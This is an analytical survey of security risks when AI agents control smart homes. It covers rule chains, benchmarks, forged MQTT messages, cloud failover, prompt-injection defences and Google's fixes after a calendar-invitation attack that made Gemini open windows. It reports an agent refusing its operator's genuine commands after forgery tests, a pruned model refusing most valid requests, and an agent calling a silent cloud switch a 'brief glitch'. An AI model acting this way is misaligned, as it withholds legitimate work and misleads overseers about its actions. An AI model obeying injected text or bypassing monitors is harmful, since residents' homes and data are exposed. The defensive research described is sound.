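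The set *G* of operations that a program's credentials allow therefore understates what the program can do. Let *R* be the set of operations it can cause. *R* starts as *G*. If an operation in *R* can trigger a rule, the rule's operation is added to *R*, until there are no more to add. Here *G* contains only (heater, on), but *R* also contains (window, open). If the agent's task requires the heater, the agent isn't overprivileged, yet it can open the window. A new automation can enlarge *R* for every program in the home without changing any program's token.

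*Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Wang, Datta and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways rules connect. In an explicit chain, one rule's action is the next rule's trigger. For example, one rule unlocks a door, and another sends a text message whenever the door unlocks. In an implicit chain, the rules affect each other through something they share, such as the air in a room. A rule that turns on a heater can warm the room enough to trigger another rule that opens a window. Someone who reads both rules can spot an explicit chain, but an implicit one is harder to see because neither rule mentions the other's device.

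Wang and colleagues also describe a mistake that an agent could easily make. Suppose the rule opens the window above 30 °C, but only between 8 am and 6 pm when the owner is at home. If a second rule opens the window above 30 °C without those conditions, the window will open at any hour, even when the owner is out. An agent asked to keep the bedroom cool might well add the second rule without reading the first.

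### How often rules interact

Ding and Hu found that 185 official SmartThings apps could form 162 hidden chains, 37 of them highly risky. They analysed the apps' code and descriptions, so these are possible chains among all the apps, and no single home would have had them all. They scored risk by how far a chain's effects differ from those of approved apps, so "highly risky" is closer in meaning to "unusual" than to "likely to cause harm".

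Wang and colleagues knew how many people had installed each of 315,393 IFTTT rules, but not which rules each household combined. They used the installation counts to simulate plausible households, and 66 per cent of these had at least one potentially harmful interaction between rules. The simulated households are probably reasonably similar to real ones.

Code can't show whether a heater is powerful enough to warm a sensor. *IoTSafe*, a system that tests devices while they run, confirmed only 39 of 130 potential physical interactions. Counts of these interactions based on code alone are probably too high.

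The best physical evidence comes from a real house that Ozmen, Celik and colleagues (2021) fitted with 14 controllable devices, six sensors and 39 popular apps for *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities*. They measured each device's effect on the sensors for 30 minutes, built a model of the house and searched it for combinations that broke safety rules or that the owner wouldn't have intended. They found 16 and reproduced all of them with the real devices.

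In one case, the robot vacuum started when the owner set the home to "away". The motion sensor detected the vacuum, and an app responded by unlocking the patio door, so anyone outside could enter. In a longer chain, the vacuum's movement turned on the heater, and the warmth turned on a light. The researchers' model predicted that the heater would trigger the light after 56 seconds, and in the house it took about 65. The window example wasn't among the 16, but this chain shows that a heater can trigger another device by warming the air.

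Only one of the 16 cases unlocked a door. Most of the others turned on a light or television or phoned the owner, for example when the kitchen waste disposal unit set off a sound sensor. Ozmen and colleagues chose the apps themselves, so their result shows that such chains occur but not how common they are.

The chains also depended on where the devices were. When the researchers moved the television and two sensors, three of the physical links that had caused problems disappeared and two new ones appeared. Even if an agent correctly checks a new automation against the others, its result may therefore no longer hold after someone rearranges the living room.

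### Harm without an attacker

Automations can interact in unsafe ways without an attacker. The vacuum would have unlocked the patio door whether or not a burglar was waiting. Ozmen and colleagues also describe an app that turns on the lights when it detects smoke and another that locks the door when the lights come on. Each does what its owner wanted, but together they could trap the residents in a fire.

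*TAPInspector* (2021), a study of how rules interact when they run at the same time or with delays, gives the example of a misconfigured heater rule. The owner wants the rule to switch off the heater's outlet above 25 °C, but she mistakenly selects the outlet that powers the temperature sensor's hub. When the room reaches 25 °C, the hub loses power, no new readings arrive, and the heater stays on past 29 °C.

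Blocking suspicious actions can also be dangerous. Ozmen and colleagues point out that a safeguard that keeps the door locked while the owner is out might also keep it locked during a fire.

People made these mistakes before agents existed, but someone who writes a rule by hand at least knows it exists. An agent could write twenty rules in an afternoon, and the owner may read none of them. An agent could also pick the wrong outlet, especially in a home where several have similar names.

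### Wrong devices and impossible requests

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on instructions for 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices. In the hardest category for most of the stronger models, each request combined several actions, some of which were impossible because the home lacked the device or function. The model had to carry out the possible actions and report an error for the rest. OpenAI's o3-mini, with worked examples in its prompt, did best, getting 38.49 per cent of these requests entirely right. This result is historical, as o3-mini is long out of date.

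The same run scored 85.57 per cent on F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers. F1 = 2*PQ*/(*P* + *Q*), where *P* is the share of the model's operations that were right and *Q* is the share of the required operations that it produced. A model that gets five operations out of six right scores 83 per cent on F1 but fails the request.

The two results are consistent. The mixed requests involved 6.2 operations on average. If a model got each operation right 85.57 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete about 0.8557⁶·² ≈ 38 per cent of requests without a mistake. A model can therefore be fairly reliable on each device and still make a mistake in most long requests.

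Some failures are also more serious than others. GPT-4o, given no examples, got none of the 97 entirely impossible multi-device requests completely right, but its F1 score of 55 per cent shows that it recognised many of the impossible parts. Some of its errors across the benchmark were only in the format, such as unwanted quotation marks around a setting. In another error, it sent a command to an air purifier that the storeroom didn't have, which a real hub would reject. Errors are dangerous when the model picks a device that exists but is the wrong one, such as the wrong door.

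The table compares these results with two sets from 2026. The figures in different rows don't all measure the same thing.

| Tasks | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed requests, 2025 | Every part right | 38.5% |
| Mixed requests, 2025 | F1 | 85.6% |
| Mixed requests, 2026 | F1 | 89.9% |
| Repairing faults, 2026 | F1 | 48.6% |
| All household tasks, 2026 | Task passed | 85.2% |
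| Writing automations, 2026 | Right trigger and right action | 70.7% |
| Using stored preferences, 2026 | Task passed | 88.0% |

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used 250 mixed requests from HomeBench and reported only F1. Their best score, 89.9 per cent, should be compared with 85.6 per cent rather than 38.5, so the improvement is about four points. That improvement may be chance, because their margin of error was up to 6.2 points. By the same rough calculation as before, their best score would mean the model got about half the requests entirely right.

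Their best score on repairs, 48.6 per cent, comes from 25 test cases and has a margin of error of ten points. They compared the agent's commands with a reference answer, so an agent that fixed the fault in another valid way could have lost marks.

The last three rows come from *SMH-Bench*, which tests device control more strictly. The home must end up in the right state, with every device unrelated to the request unchanged. For an automation, the simulator checks when the rule would run and what it would do. At the best model's rate, about three in ten automations would be wrong, and each would repeat the error every time it ran until someone noticed.

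### Why task success does not measure security

These tests don't check who is behind a request. An agent that opened the kitchen window because of a planted note could pass, since the right window would open and nothing else would change. An agent that scores better on stored preferences could even be less secure, because if it reliably applies every note, it will also apply false ones.

The rule against changing other devices helps a little, since it would catch an agent that locked the front door but also unlocked the back one. But *SMH-Bench*'s simulator responds to a command by updating the device named in it, so an agent that turned up the heater would presumably pass, even in a home where the heat would cause a window to open.

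A test made up only of impossible requests can mislead in the opposite way. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026), Zhang, Lange and colleagues at Amazon studied pruning, which removes parts of a model so that it needs less memory and computing power. Before pruning, a small model with four billion parameters refused 7.7 per cent of valid HomeBench requests. After the researchers removed half of the model with one method and retrained it, it withheld action on 99.9 per cent of impossible requests but also refused 80.8 per cent of valid ones.

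The models were worst at choosing the device even before pruning, and pruning impaired this step more than choosing the operation. A heavily pruned model might correctly choose to switch something off but fail to identify which outlet. All the models came from one family, Qwen, and removing 70 per cent of the specialised components from one with a different structure had almost no effect. Owners of small hubs therefore needn't assume that every compact model performs this poorly.

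### Letting a language model play the resident

Researchers can also use language models to look for unsafe combinations. *From Ideal to Real* (Li, Ban and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated home by fuzzing, which means feeding software many varied inputs and watching for failures. A language model supplied the inputs by acting as the resident.

The simulated home was a single room with seven devices, including a heater, an air conditioner and a window. The simulator used real weather records from 2018 to 2023 for outdoor conditions. Every 30 minutes, it gave the model the time, temperature, humidity and state of each device, and prompted it for a way to make the room comfortable. Every minute, a checker tested the room against ten safety rules, such as not running the heater and air conditioner together and keeping the window closed when nobody is home. Each rule's violation rate is the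 share of checks that found it broken.

The home broke four of the ten rules without a language model and all ten with one, and the model made it break every rule more often. The rules most at risk concerned the temperature range, the humidity range and the window. The home without a model did worst in cold months, while the homes with a model did worst in hot months, with another peak in violations in January. A home that passes a test in one season may therefore fail in another.

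The researchers take the extra violations as a sign of how unpredictable real residents are, but they didn't compare the models with real residents. They also didn't try random commands, so it's unclear whether a language model finds more problems than ordinary fuzzing. The three models, two versions of Vicuna and one of Llama 2, were years out of date, and the instructions may have confused them. The researchers gave the models a sample of an ideal answer that puts the room at 0 °C in one line and 16 °C in another. For most devices, 1 meant on, but for the window it meant closed, so a model that mixed these up would have left the window open.

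This may not matter much for finding violations, because a tester can replay each one and decide whether it could happen in a real home, however odd the command that caused it. The experiment also resembles a home where an unattended agent controls the heating. Nobody attacked these models, and their instructions told them to consider security, yet they still opened the window when they shouldn't have.

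## Agents on the home network: message brokers and cloud fallback

An agent that controls a home's heating may run on a company's servers, on a machine in the home or partly on each. The choice affects who receives the household's data, how much an intruder can access and whether anyone can later find out who sent a command.

### Three places to run an agent

Zhan and colleagues describe three arrangements. In the first, the agent runs in the cloud and sends commands to the home. In the second, several agents run on machines in the home and pass messages to each other through a local broker, without needing the cloud in normal use. In the third, agents at home control the devices, but a model in the cloud does the heavy computing.

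| Arrangement | What leaves the home | What one compromised part can reach | Where commands are logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the cloud | Sensor readings, commands and prompts | Possibly every home the server controls | With the provider, in one place |
| Everything at home | Nothing in normal use | Whatever that machine's logins to the broker and hub allow | On the household's machines, if someone has set this up |
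| Agents at home, models in the cloud | Prompts and any readings in them | Either of the above | Device commands at home, prompts with the provider |

A flaw in the cloud can affect many homes at once, as it did with DJI's vacuum cleaners. runZero's *Aqara Board IoT insecure debug API* (2026) describes a cloud service, run by the device maker Aqara, that passed commands to the company's MQTT broker without checking who had sent them. Combined with three other flaws, this could have let an outsider take over locks, cameras and hubs. Sammy Azdoufal, who had also found the DJI problem, discovered the flaws in March 2026, and Aqara said on 20 April that it had fixed the missing sender check.

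If everything runs at home, an intruder has to break into each household separately, but may face few barriers once inside. According to Home Assistant's *Security* page, the hub "assumes every user is trusted" and doesn't enforce differences between users' privileges. It reserves some tools for administrators, but Home Assistant won't accept reports that a logged-in user has got around such a limit. Giving each agent its own restricted account is therefore weak protection against an intruder who takes over one of them.

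Certain Home Assistant apps accepted requests from any device on the same network without a login, a flaw rated 9.7 out of 10, according to NVD. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Home Assistant Green mDNS Server-Side Request Forgery Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in a ready-made hub that someone on the local network could have used as one step towards complete control. Home Assistant has fixed both flaws, but until owners installed the updates, an attacker could have exploited either one from a hacked camera on the same Wi-Fi.

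ESPHome, software for small home automation devices, lets Home Assistant connect directly to each device without a broker. *Security and robustness analysis of encrypted communications for local home automation* (2026) compares this design with MQTT. If every device has its own key, an intruder who copies one key gets access to only that device, but reusing keys weakens this protection. With a broker, a compromised device may be able to read other devices' messages, depending on the topic permissions. Neither design helps much against someone who takes over Home Assistant, since it can command all the devices.

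### Three agents and one broker

In the home where Zhan and colleagues timed the lamps, the Mac mini ran the coordinating agent and the MQTT broker. The Android phone ran a second agent, and the small Intel PC ran a third and connected the broker to Home Assistant. The agents controlled five lights and three switches, and the home also had a camera, two motion sensors, a speaker and a microphone. Tailscale software linked the machines in an encrypted private network, and the broker wasn't open to the public internet.

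All three agents used the OpenClaw framework. The agent on the Mac mini used Claude Opus 4.6, the one on the phone used Gemini 3.1 Pro and the one on the PC used GPT-5.2. These models run in data centres, so this home had the third arrangement, although Zhan and colleagues present it as the second.

The threat model includes three kinds of attacker. One has remote access, for example through a stolen login or an exposed broker. Another has physical access to a machine, such as a stolen phone. The third is a rogue agent already in the system, perhaps because a compromised skill has installed its own MQTT program. The threat model excludes prompt injection as a separate problem from where the agents run.

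### Why the broker accepted forged messages

Each message between the agents had a label giving the sender's name, the time, an identifier and the message type. Zhan and colleagues checked 100 ordinary commands and found all the labels complete. They then sent four kinds of message that a secure system would reject, and the broker accepted them all.

| Message | Why the broker accepted it | Possible result |
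|---|---|---|
| No sender | The broker doesn't read the label | Nobody can trace the command |
| False sender | Nothing ties the name in the label to the login | Another agent gets the blame |
| Copy of an earlier message | Nothing marks the message as already used | The command runs again |
| Direct command to a safety-critical topic | No topic permission forbids it | The command bypasses the agents' own checks |

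Even a broker that checks logins and topics doesn't interpret a message's contents, including its label. The sending program writes its own label, so the 100 complete labels show only that honest programs filled them in. Tailscale's encryption doesn't prevent forgery either, because it protects messages in transit between machines and the forger already has a login to the broker. Message signing and topic permissions could close these gaps, but Zhan and colleagues found neither in the agent frameworks they used.

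The broker accepted the messages, but the results don't show how often a forged one made a device act. The timings suggest that one could. Commands took an average of 116.7 milliseconds to produce a confirmed change, which is probably too short to include a call to a cloud model, so an ordinary program probably passed them on. A forged command sent this way wouldn't pass through a model that might refuse it.

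### Half a second to stop a lock

Zhan and colleagues conclude from the 116.7-millisecond figure that a safety monitor could stop a dangerous command in time. They assume that a door lock takes half a second to operate and a motorised valve takes one to two seconds. They accept that a solid-state relay, an electronic switch with no moving parts, is too fast for the monitor because it operates in under five milliseconds.

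Logging an unlock command doesn't stop the door from unlocking, however. Suppose a monitoring program reads every message at the broker and can send a command to lock the door again. The unlock message reaches the broker after about 36 milliseconds, and Home Assistant has sent the command to the lock by about 93. If the bolt then takes 500 milliseconds to open, it finishes at about 593. The monitor's command would also take about 93 milliseconds, so the monitor would have to send it by about 500 milliseconds for it to arrive before the bolt finishes opening. This leaves the monitor about 464 milliseconds to evaluate the message.

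A monitor could easily apply a simple rule, such as never unlocking the door at night, in that time. A cloud model might take longer, and a person certainly would. The lock would also have to accept a new command while its bolt was moving, and some locks may not. Zhan and colleagues didn't build a monitor, and the one in this example has a fairly easy task because the command to reverse is known. Reversing a command to release water or show a camera's picture wouldn't undo what had already happened.

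Message speed varied with the machine, and messages from the small PC to the Mac mini took about 64 milliseconds. When Zhan and colleagues later added two more machines, publishing a message to four agents one after another took 55 milliseconds, compared with 35 milliseconds for one agent. Publishing a single message on a shared topic took 35 milliseconds regardless of how many agents were listening, so a stop command should be sent on a shared topic. These figures cover only the time to publish a message, and an agent that has to call its model before stopping would still be slow.

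### When a phone changes networks

A monitor cannot observe an agent while the two are disconnected. When Zhan and colleagues switched off the phone's Wi-Fi and made it reconnect through a USB cable, it took 35.7 seconds to reach the broker again, including 33.6 seconds to recover the network connection. In a separate test with 50 trials, reconnecting to the broker alone took 9.3 milliseconds on average, so a faster broker would do almost nothing to shorten the outage.

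They warn that an agent might operate a device just before losing contact, which would delay the log entry for that action by more than half a minute. An attacker who could disrupt the Wi-Fi could choose when that happened. But the phone sent its commands to the lamps through the broker, so it couldn't have switched any lamps while contact was lost.

The risk is greater for devices that an agent controls by another route. A second phone, added later, ran an agent that operated devices through their makers' own apps because the devices had no API. Its commands presumably went through the makers' servers, so the broker might have no record of them even when the connection was working.

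The USB link is a tool for app developers that few households would use this way. Zhan and colleagues expect a phone that switches to the mobile network to reconnect sooner, and they call their result a conservative upper bound. That holds only if the phone has another network to switch to. A phone in a cellar or with a flat battery could be out of contact for hours.

### Data that left the home

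Zhan and colleagues recorded the small PC's network traffic for ten minutes while the system published 50 messages, read sensors 200 times and sent 30 commands to lights. None of this traffic went to an outside address. For comparison, ten calls to OpenAI's model interface sent 64,981 bytes to three outside addresses.

This compares device commands with model calls, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the workloads don't match. The PC's agent used GPT-5.2, so if no data left the PC, it presumably didn't call its model during the ten minutes. The measurement also didn't cover the Mac mini, where the coordinating agent used Claude. When an agent uses a cloud model to decide whether to turn on the hall light, the prompt may include the motion sensor's latest reading.

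The system also copied all the agents' messages to a channel that a person monitored through Telegram, a cloud messaging service, so the content of the lamp commands probably left the home as well. The zero shows that switching a lamp through a local broker doesn't require the internet, but not that this household's data stayed in the home.

In another test, the researchers sent the phone's agent 109 kilobytes of sensor data, which they say was more than its local model could handle. The agent framework then sent the work to Anthropic's cloud interface without notice. The messages on the broker looked the same as before, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch". The researchers found out because they were recording network traffic, which showed ten requests to look up Anthropic's address, up from none.

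It isn't clear what the "local model" was. The only model listed for the phone is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which runs in Google's data centres. If the phone also had a small model of its own, the test showed household data leaving the home without notice. Otherwise, the data went to a second cloud company instead of the first. An owner who had agreed to use only one of the companies would still object, but the test wouldn't show that data meant to stay in the home had left it.

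The switch is a normal feature of OpenClaw. According to OpenClaw's *Model failover*, when a model fails, OpenClaw first tries other credentials with the same provider, then moves to the next model on a configured list. OpenClaw also says that scheduled jobs can use such a list, so the switch could happen at night when nobody is there to notice. An owner who wants to keep data at home should presumably leave cloud models off the list.

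The drawback is that an overloaded agent might then stop working, perhaps when the heating needs adjusting. Zhan and colleagues suggest either blocking the cloud for sensitive data or logging each switch to the cloud. The log would let the owner find out what had happened and change the settings, though it wouldn't retrieve data already sent.

An attacker could force a switch by sending too much data, as the researchers did. The data then goes to the model provider, so the attacker doesn't receive it unless they can get into the owner's account there. The attacker might gain more from the change of model, because the next model on the list could be cheaper and easier to manipulate.

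### Agents that drift apart or stop listening

Zhan and colleagues also saw two failures they hadn't planned to test. In the first, the agents had no shared files, so they copied whole task descriptions into their messages. Each agent then changed its own copy, and within minutes the copies differed without any agent noticing. In the second, one agent took part in an experiment through the broker, but its Telegram conversation contained no trace of it. A resident who asked such an agent on Telegram what it had just done might get a wrong answer.

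To fix this, the researchers added a shared record that keeps old versions and flags conflicting changes. A separate agent maintains the record and has no device credentials, so an attacker who took over that agent couldn't use it to open anything. But the record draws on copies of the broker's messages, including the sender's name, so a forged name could end up in the record people would check to find out who sent a command.

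The other failure came after the tests with forged messages, when the coordinating agent began to treat everything on the broker as a possible attack and refused genuine commands from its operator. The researchers had to confirm over Telegram that the commands were real.

The agent's distrust was reasonable, because it had no way to tell a genuine message from a forged one. An ordinary program would have gone on obeying both. But an attacker could use this caution to lock residents out of their own system by sending obvious forgeries. Zhan and colleagues write that such an attack "requires no actual compromise", but the attacker would still need to be able to publish to the broker. They saw the failure once, in one agent, so it's unknown how many forgeries are needed to cause it or whether other models react the same way.

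A household with only one way to reach its agents would have had no simple way to recover. Here the second way was a cloud service, so a home that had disconnected from the internet would have needed another, such as a button on the hub. The lights should also work from a wall switch, regardless of what information the agents hold.

### How many brokers and gateways are open

An attacker needs access to the broker to forge a message, and some owners leave the broker open to anyone. *Security Analysis of a Communication Protocol* (2026) notes that brokers with default settings often accept anonymous connections and lack topic permissions, and that MQTT doesn't encrypt messages by default.

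*Unauthenticated Message Queues are a Problem*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports more than 650,000 machines with an MQTT service open to the internet. About 74 per cent accepted a connection without a login. Only 28,595 were visibly in use, meaning that they sent at least one message within a minute. Some messages contained addresses of security camera streams, but many were harmless readings such as weather data.

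The report's totals are inconsistent, because it lists 407,000 machines worldwide that let a stranger subscribe to messages but 429,084 in South Korea alone. The 74 per cent figure is also misleading for other countries, because nearly all the South Korean machines accepted strangers, compared with 27 per cent of those in the United States. Censys adds that permission to read messages doesn't imply permission to publish them, so the scan doesn't show how many of these brokers would have accepted a forged command. It also doesn't show how many were in homes.

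Attackers can also get in through tool servers, because the MCP standard doesn't require a login. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* found 12,520 that anyone could reach on 28 April 2026, but classed only 74, or 0.6 per cent, as serving smart homes or other connected devices. It sorted the servers by the names of their tools without running the tools, so some home servers may be among those it couldn't classify. The total number of reachable servers had passed 21,000 by 6 May. The small share is reassuring, but it doesn't reduce the risk to a household whose open server can unlock its door.

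Counts of exposed OpenClaw installations vary much more. By default, OpenClaw's gateway, the program that receives requests for the agent, accepts connections only from its own computer. Yet Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 installations on the public internet on 31 January 2026. The security company SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 at 28,663 IP addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, repeats a figure of about 500,000 for late March.

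Some of the difference is probably real growth. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that exposure kept rising after the company's first scan as more people adopted the program. But the scans also counted different things, as the gap between SecurityScorecard's counts of installations and addresses shows. None of the three figures shows how many of the agents controlled a device in a home.

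Attackers have started looking for these systems. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) reported scans for both in two weeks of logs from a small web server. The server hosted a few low-traffic sites, so the scanners probably weren't choosing their targets carefully. Owners of open gateways therefore can't count on being too unimportant to be found.

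### Does the arrangement matter more than the model?

Zhan and colleagues ran their experiment in one home, left out prompt injection and didn't test protection of either the network or the model, so it can't support their conclusion that where agents run and how they communicate determines security "more than any model-level or prompt-level mitigation".

The evidence offered for the claim is a comparison of two agents. One runs in the cloud with excellent safeguards but reportedly sends out 65 kilobytes of data each time it plans, though that figure is the total for ten model calls. The other runs at home with no safeguards, sends nothing out and has its commands logged within 117 milliseconds. More importantly, the comparison covers privacy and logging speed, neither of which shows whether an agent would open a window for a stranger.

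If the calendar invitation that fooled Gemini also fooled the coordinating agent in this home, the agent's command to open the window would have a genuine sender, a valid login and a permitted topic. A broker that checked all three would deliver it. A better model might ignore the invitation, but it couldn't stop a forged message sent straight to the program that controls the lights.

Reports of weaknesses in OpenClaw seem to support Zhan and colleagues. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted the reported weaknesses by type and found that faulty access control made up 35.3 per cent, exposure 18.4 per cent and injection of all kinds 16.7 per cent. But these are shares of reports and don't measure harm, so a missing login check that developers fix in a day counts as much as a prompt injection problem that nobody knows how to fix.

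According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), attacks through the text that the model reads matter more than their number suggests, because they bypass the rules the program enforces while it runs. Of 470 security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026, 11 concerned this text and one concerned communication between agents. Such counts can be misleading about how much attention prompt injection and the forged messages in Zhan and colleagues' home deserve.

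The choice of model also appears to affect security. In Huang and colleagues' test of poisoned tools, file theft failed in three applications because the model refused to carry it out. OpenClaw advises users to put model strength before cost for agents that have tools or read untrusted text.

Evidence from industry doesn't settle the question either. Zhan and colleagues point out that unauthenticated messages, diverging records and gaps during network changes are familiar problems in industrial control, and they expect the established remedies to work in homes. But those remedies rely on machines running fixed programs, and an agent can change its behaviour because of what a message contains. *PLCBench* (2026) tests whether an attacking agent that can reach an industrial controller can also cause lasting physical effects, which is a separate question from how to protect an agent that belongs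 there. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), issued by nine agencies from seven countries, covers language models and agents in industrial systems but offers guidance rather than measurements.

A fair test would run the same home with checks at the broker, with protection for the model, with both, and with neither. Researchers would attack each version with forged messages and injected text, then count the wrong device actions. The broker checks would probably stop most of the forgeries but little of the injected text, so which defense matters more would depend on the attacks a household faces. In a home where strangers can't reach the broker but the agent reads everyone's e-mail, the model is probably the weaker point.

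## Detection filters and user confirmation

An agent that reads a household's e-mail and controls its devices needs safeguards against instructions from strangers, such as an e-mail telling it to open a window. Developers can train the model to ignore these instructions, run separate software to detect them, or require the user's confirmation before the agent acts. Google did all three after the calendar study, but it has published too little for outsiders to judge how well they work.

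### Training the model to resist

To make a model more resistant to instructions hidden in outside text, developers train it on such text until it ignores those instructions and carries out the user's request. SecurityWeek reports that Google did this for Gemini 2.5, using a program that kept generating new attacks. Those attacks targeted sensitive information, so it's unclear how much the training helps when the hidden instruction is to switch on a boiler.

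Developers can also change the prompt instead of the model. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, includes several simple versions of this defense. One puts the user's task in brackets and reminds the model after every tool result to follow only that task. Another labels where outside text starts and ends. A third has a model paraphrase the outside text first, which may break up wording that an attack relies on, but a faithful paraphrase would still contain any malicious request, such as one to open a window.

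These methods make an attack less likely to succeed, but the measured effect depends on how developers test them. An injection with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A resistance figure therefore means little without the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the other active defences. Attackers who adapt to a defence also tend to do better than fixed test sets suggest, as they did in 16 of 24 cases against the defences of the now outdated Gemini 2.0.

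Gavish (2026), who works on Google's security team, reports in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that training has reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini. He gives no rates, so readers can't tell how often attacks now succeed.

### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier is a separate program that reads text before the assistant's model does and estimates whether it contains an attack. *INFUSE* uses a second language model to judge whether a text is meant to override the assistant's instructions. Filters that look for particular words are easier to fool. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that attackers can change the formatting, alphabet or language and keep the meaning.

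Household messages are hard to classify because many of them are instructions. One partner might text the other, "Open the window when you get in," so the classifier has to distinguish instructions meant for a person from those meant for the assistant.

Real attacks are rare, so even a good classifier's warnings are unreliable. Suppose a home receives 100 messages and invitations a day, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, or 365 a year. If the home is attacked once that year and the classifier has a 90 per cent chance of catching the attack, only about one warning in 400 is real. Google can block flagged text without telling anyone, but then some genuine invitations will go unread.

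Checking the model's output avoids part of this problem, because a home has a limited number of device commands, while a message can contain anything. A command to open a window is odd after a question about the calendar, however the attacker phrased the invitation. Google describes such a check in Workspace Studio, its product for automating office work. The check compares the prompt, context and output to see whether the system has drifted from its task.

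Nassi and colleagues also recommend fixed checks, because they are harder to manipulate than a classifier. One check looks for the @ sign, which is used to call a Gemini agent by name. It would have caught their invitations that targeted the window and the boiler, but not the ones that opened a web page and a Zoom meeting, which didn't contain the sign. The paper lists the check as a defence against those too. The sign also appears in every e-mail address.

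Adding more filters helps less than it seems to. Two filters that each miss 10 per cent of attacks will together miss 1 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10 per cent if they miss the same attacks. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that separate defences rarely combine well, and they include human approval as only one of several layers.

### Running the request twice

Another proposal in the study is to compare what the assistant would do with and without the outside data and, if the results differ, ask the user to confirm the action. In the calendar attack, Gemini opens the window when the user says "thanks". Without the invitation's title in the conversation, "thanks" would trigger no command, so the software would detect the difference and ask the user.

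The software would have to remove the title from the whole conversation. The "thanks" comes one turn after Gemini fetches the calendar, so a comparison that removed only newly fetched data would find nothing.

This method doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's wording, which is an advantage over a classifier. However, people often want outside data to change what the assistant does. If the owner asks for the heating to come on an hour before her first appointment, the result should differ when the calendar is missing, so the software would ask her to confirm a legitimate command. Each comparison also needs an extra run of the model, and two runs can differ by chance. Nassi and colleagues didn't build the comparison, so they have no false-alarm rate for it.

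### Watching the tool calls

A filter that reads one message at a time can miss an attack made up of harmless-looking steps, such as reading a settings file, summarising it and sending the summary to an unfamiliar address. *AegisMCP* (Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that monitors the steps instead and runs on a small computer in the home. A program between the agent and its MCP servers records each tool call, each newly added server and each outgoing connection, but not their contents.

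Every ten seconds, the detector arranges these events in a graph that links the agent to tools, devices and internet addresses. It then gives each new link a score,

*F* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ + *w*₄*s*₄ + *w*₅*s*₅,

where the five values of *s* measure how unusual the link is in the graph, how suspicious the sequence of calls is, whether this kind of link is new, where the data is going and how much there is, and how many other links the two ends have. The weights *w* come from tuning on separate data. If *F* passes a threshold, the detector raises an alert.

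The table compares it with two simpler detectors. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless session.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms per hour | Attack scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AegisMCP | 55.7% | 0.072 | 98.5% |
| Order of tool calls only | 22.8% | 0.036 | 94.4% |
| Network traffic only | 12.7% | 0 | 97.5% |

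The researchers set each threshold to allow at most 2 per cent false positives on separate data. At its threshold, AegisMCP missed 44 per cent of the attacks and would still give a household about 12 false alarms a week. Its lead over the traffic detector is probably smaller than the second column suggests, because the traffic detector raised no false alarms and could have caught more attacks with a looser threshold. The two are almost equal in the last column.

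Conditions in the test also favoured AegisMCP. The researchers generated the traffic artificially, and 19 of the 20 devices were simulated. They labelled sessions as attacks partly by rules, such as flagging a call to a newly added server, and the detector looks for much the same signs. These figures cover data theft and malicious tool servers. The researchers tested unlocking a door at night separately, so the 55.7 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the detector would catch that kind of attack.

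The detector would probably raise an alert too late to stop a quick action. Zhan and colleagues say the alerts take less than a second, but that leaves out the time spent collecting events. With ten-second windows and a two-second allowance for events that arrive late, an alert can come about 12 seconds after the command, while an electric lock may take half a second to open. The alert could still help the owner find out what happened or stop a longer theft of data.

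The calendar attack might not trigger an alert, since it needs only one ordinary command to Google Home. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (2026) similarly notes that on office networks, a manipulated agent's traffic has the same structure as a normal agent's. It also warns that repeated false alarms can lead defenders to suppress real alerts.

### What Google changed

Nassi and colleagues sent Google their report and videos on 22 February 2025 through its reward programme for security researchers. Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy fixes, and the two sides met online on 6 March. In June, Google publicly described its layered defences. The researchers say these measures were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their attacks.

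On 26 June, Google asked them to include its response in the paper. It reported three main changes:

- Gemini asks for explicit approval of potentially risky operations, including device control and actions that cross from one app to another.
- It distinguishes better between safe and unsafe links. The researchers had used a link to steal meeting titles.
- A content classifier filters out malicious instructions.

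The Hacker News (2025) also lists notices that tell users about prompt injections. Google tested the changes by rerunning the researchers' attacks with numerous variations, but it didn't publish how many it ran or how many succeeded. SafeBreach's notification attack later got past the new defences, and Google responded by improving the classifier.

According to Gavish, Google staff respond to urgent threats by changing fixed rules, such as which actions need confirmation, because this is faster than retraining a model. To update the classifiers, they add each newly discovered attack to a catalogue, generate variations of it, train on some and test on the rest. These tests only show whether a classifier recognises variations of known attacks. Google also simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without each defence. Gavish's post doesn't mention home devices.

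One of Google's safeguards is to refuse certain commands altogether. Google's help page for the Gemini mobile app warns that home controls are "for convenience only, not safety- or security-critical purposes". Gemini won't unlock a door or complete a security action that needs a PIN, and directs the user to the Google Home app instead. It still controls heaters, blinds, shutters and power outlets, including any that the owner adds later, and can carry out some actions while the phone is locked if the owner allows it. A restriction by device type also treats an outlet the same way whatever is plugged into it.

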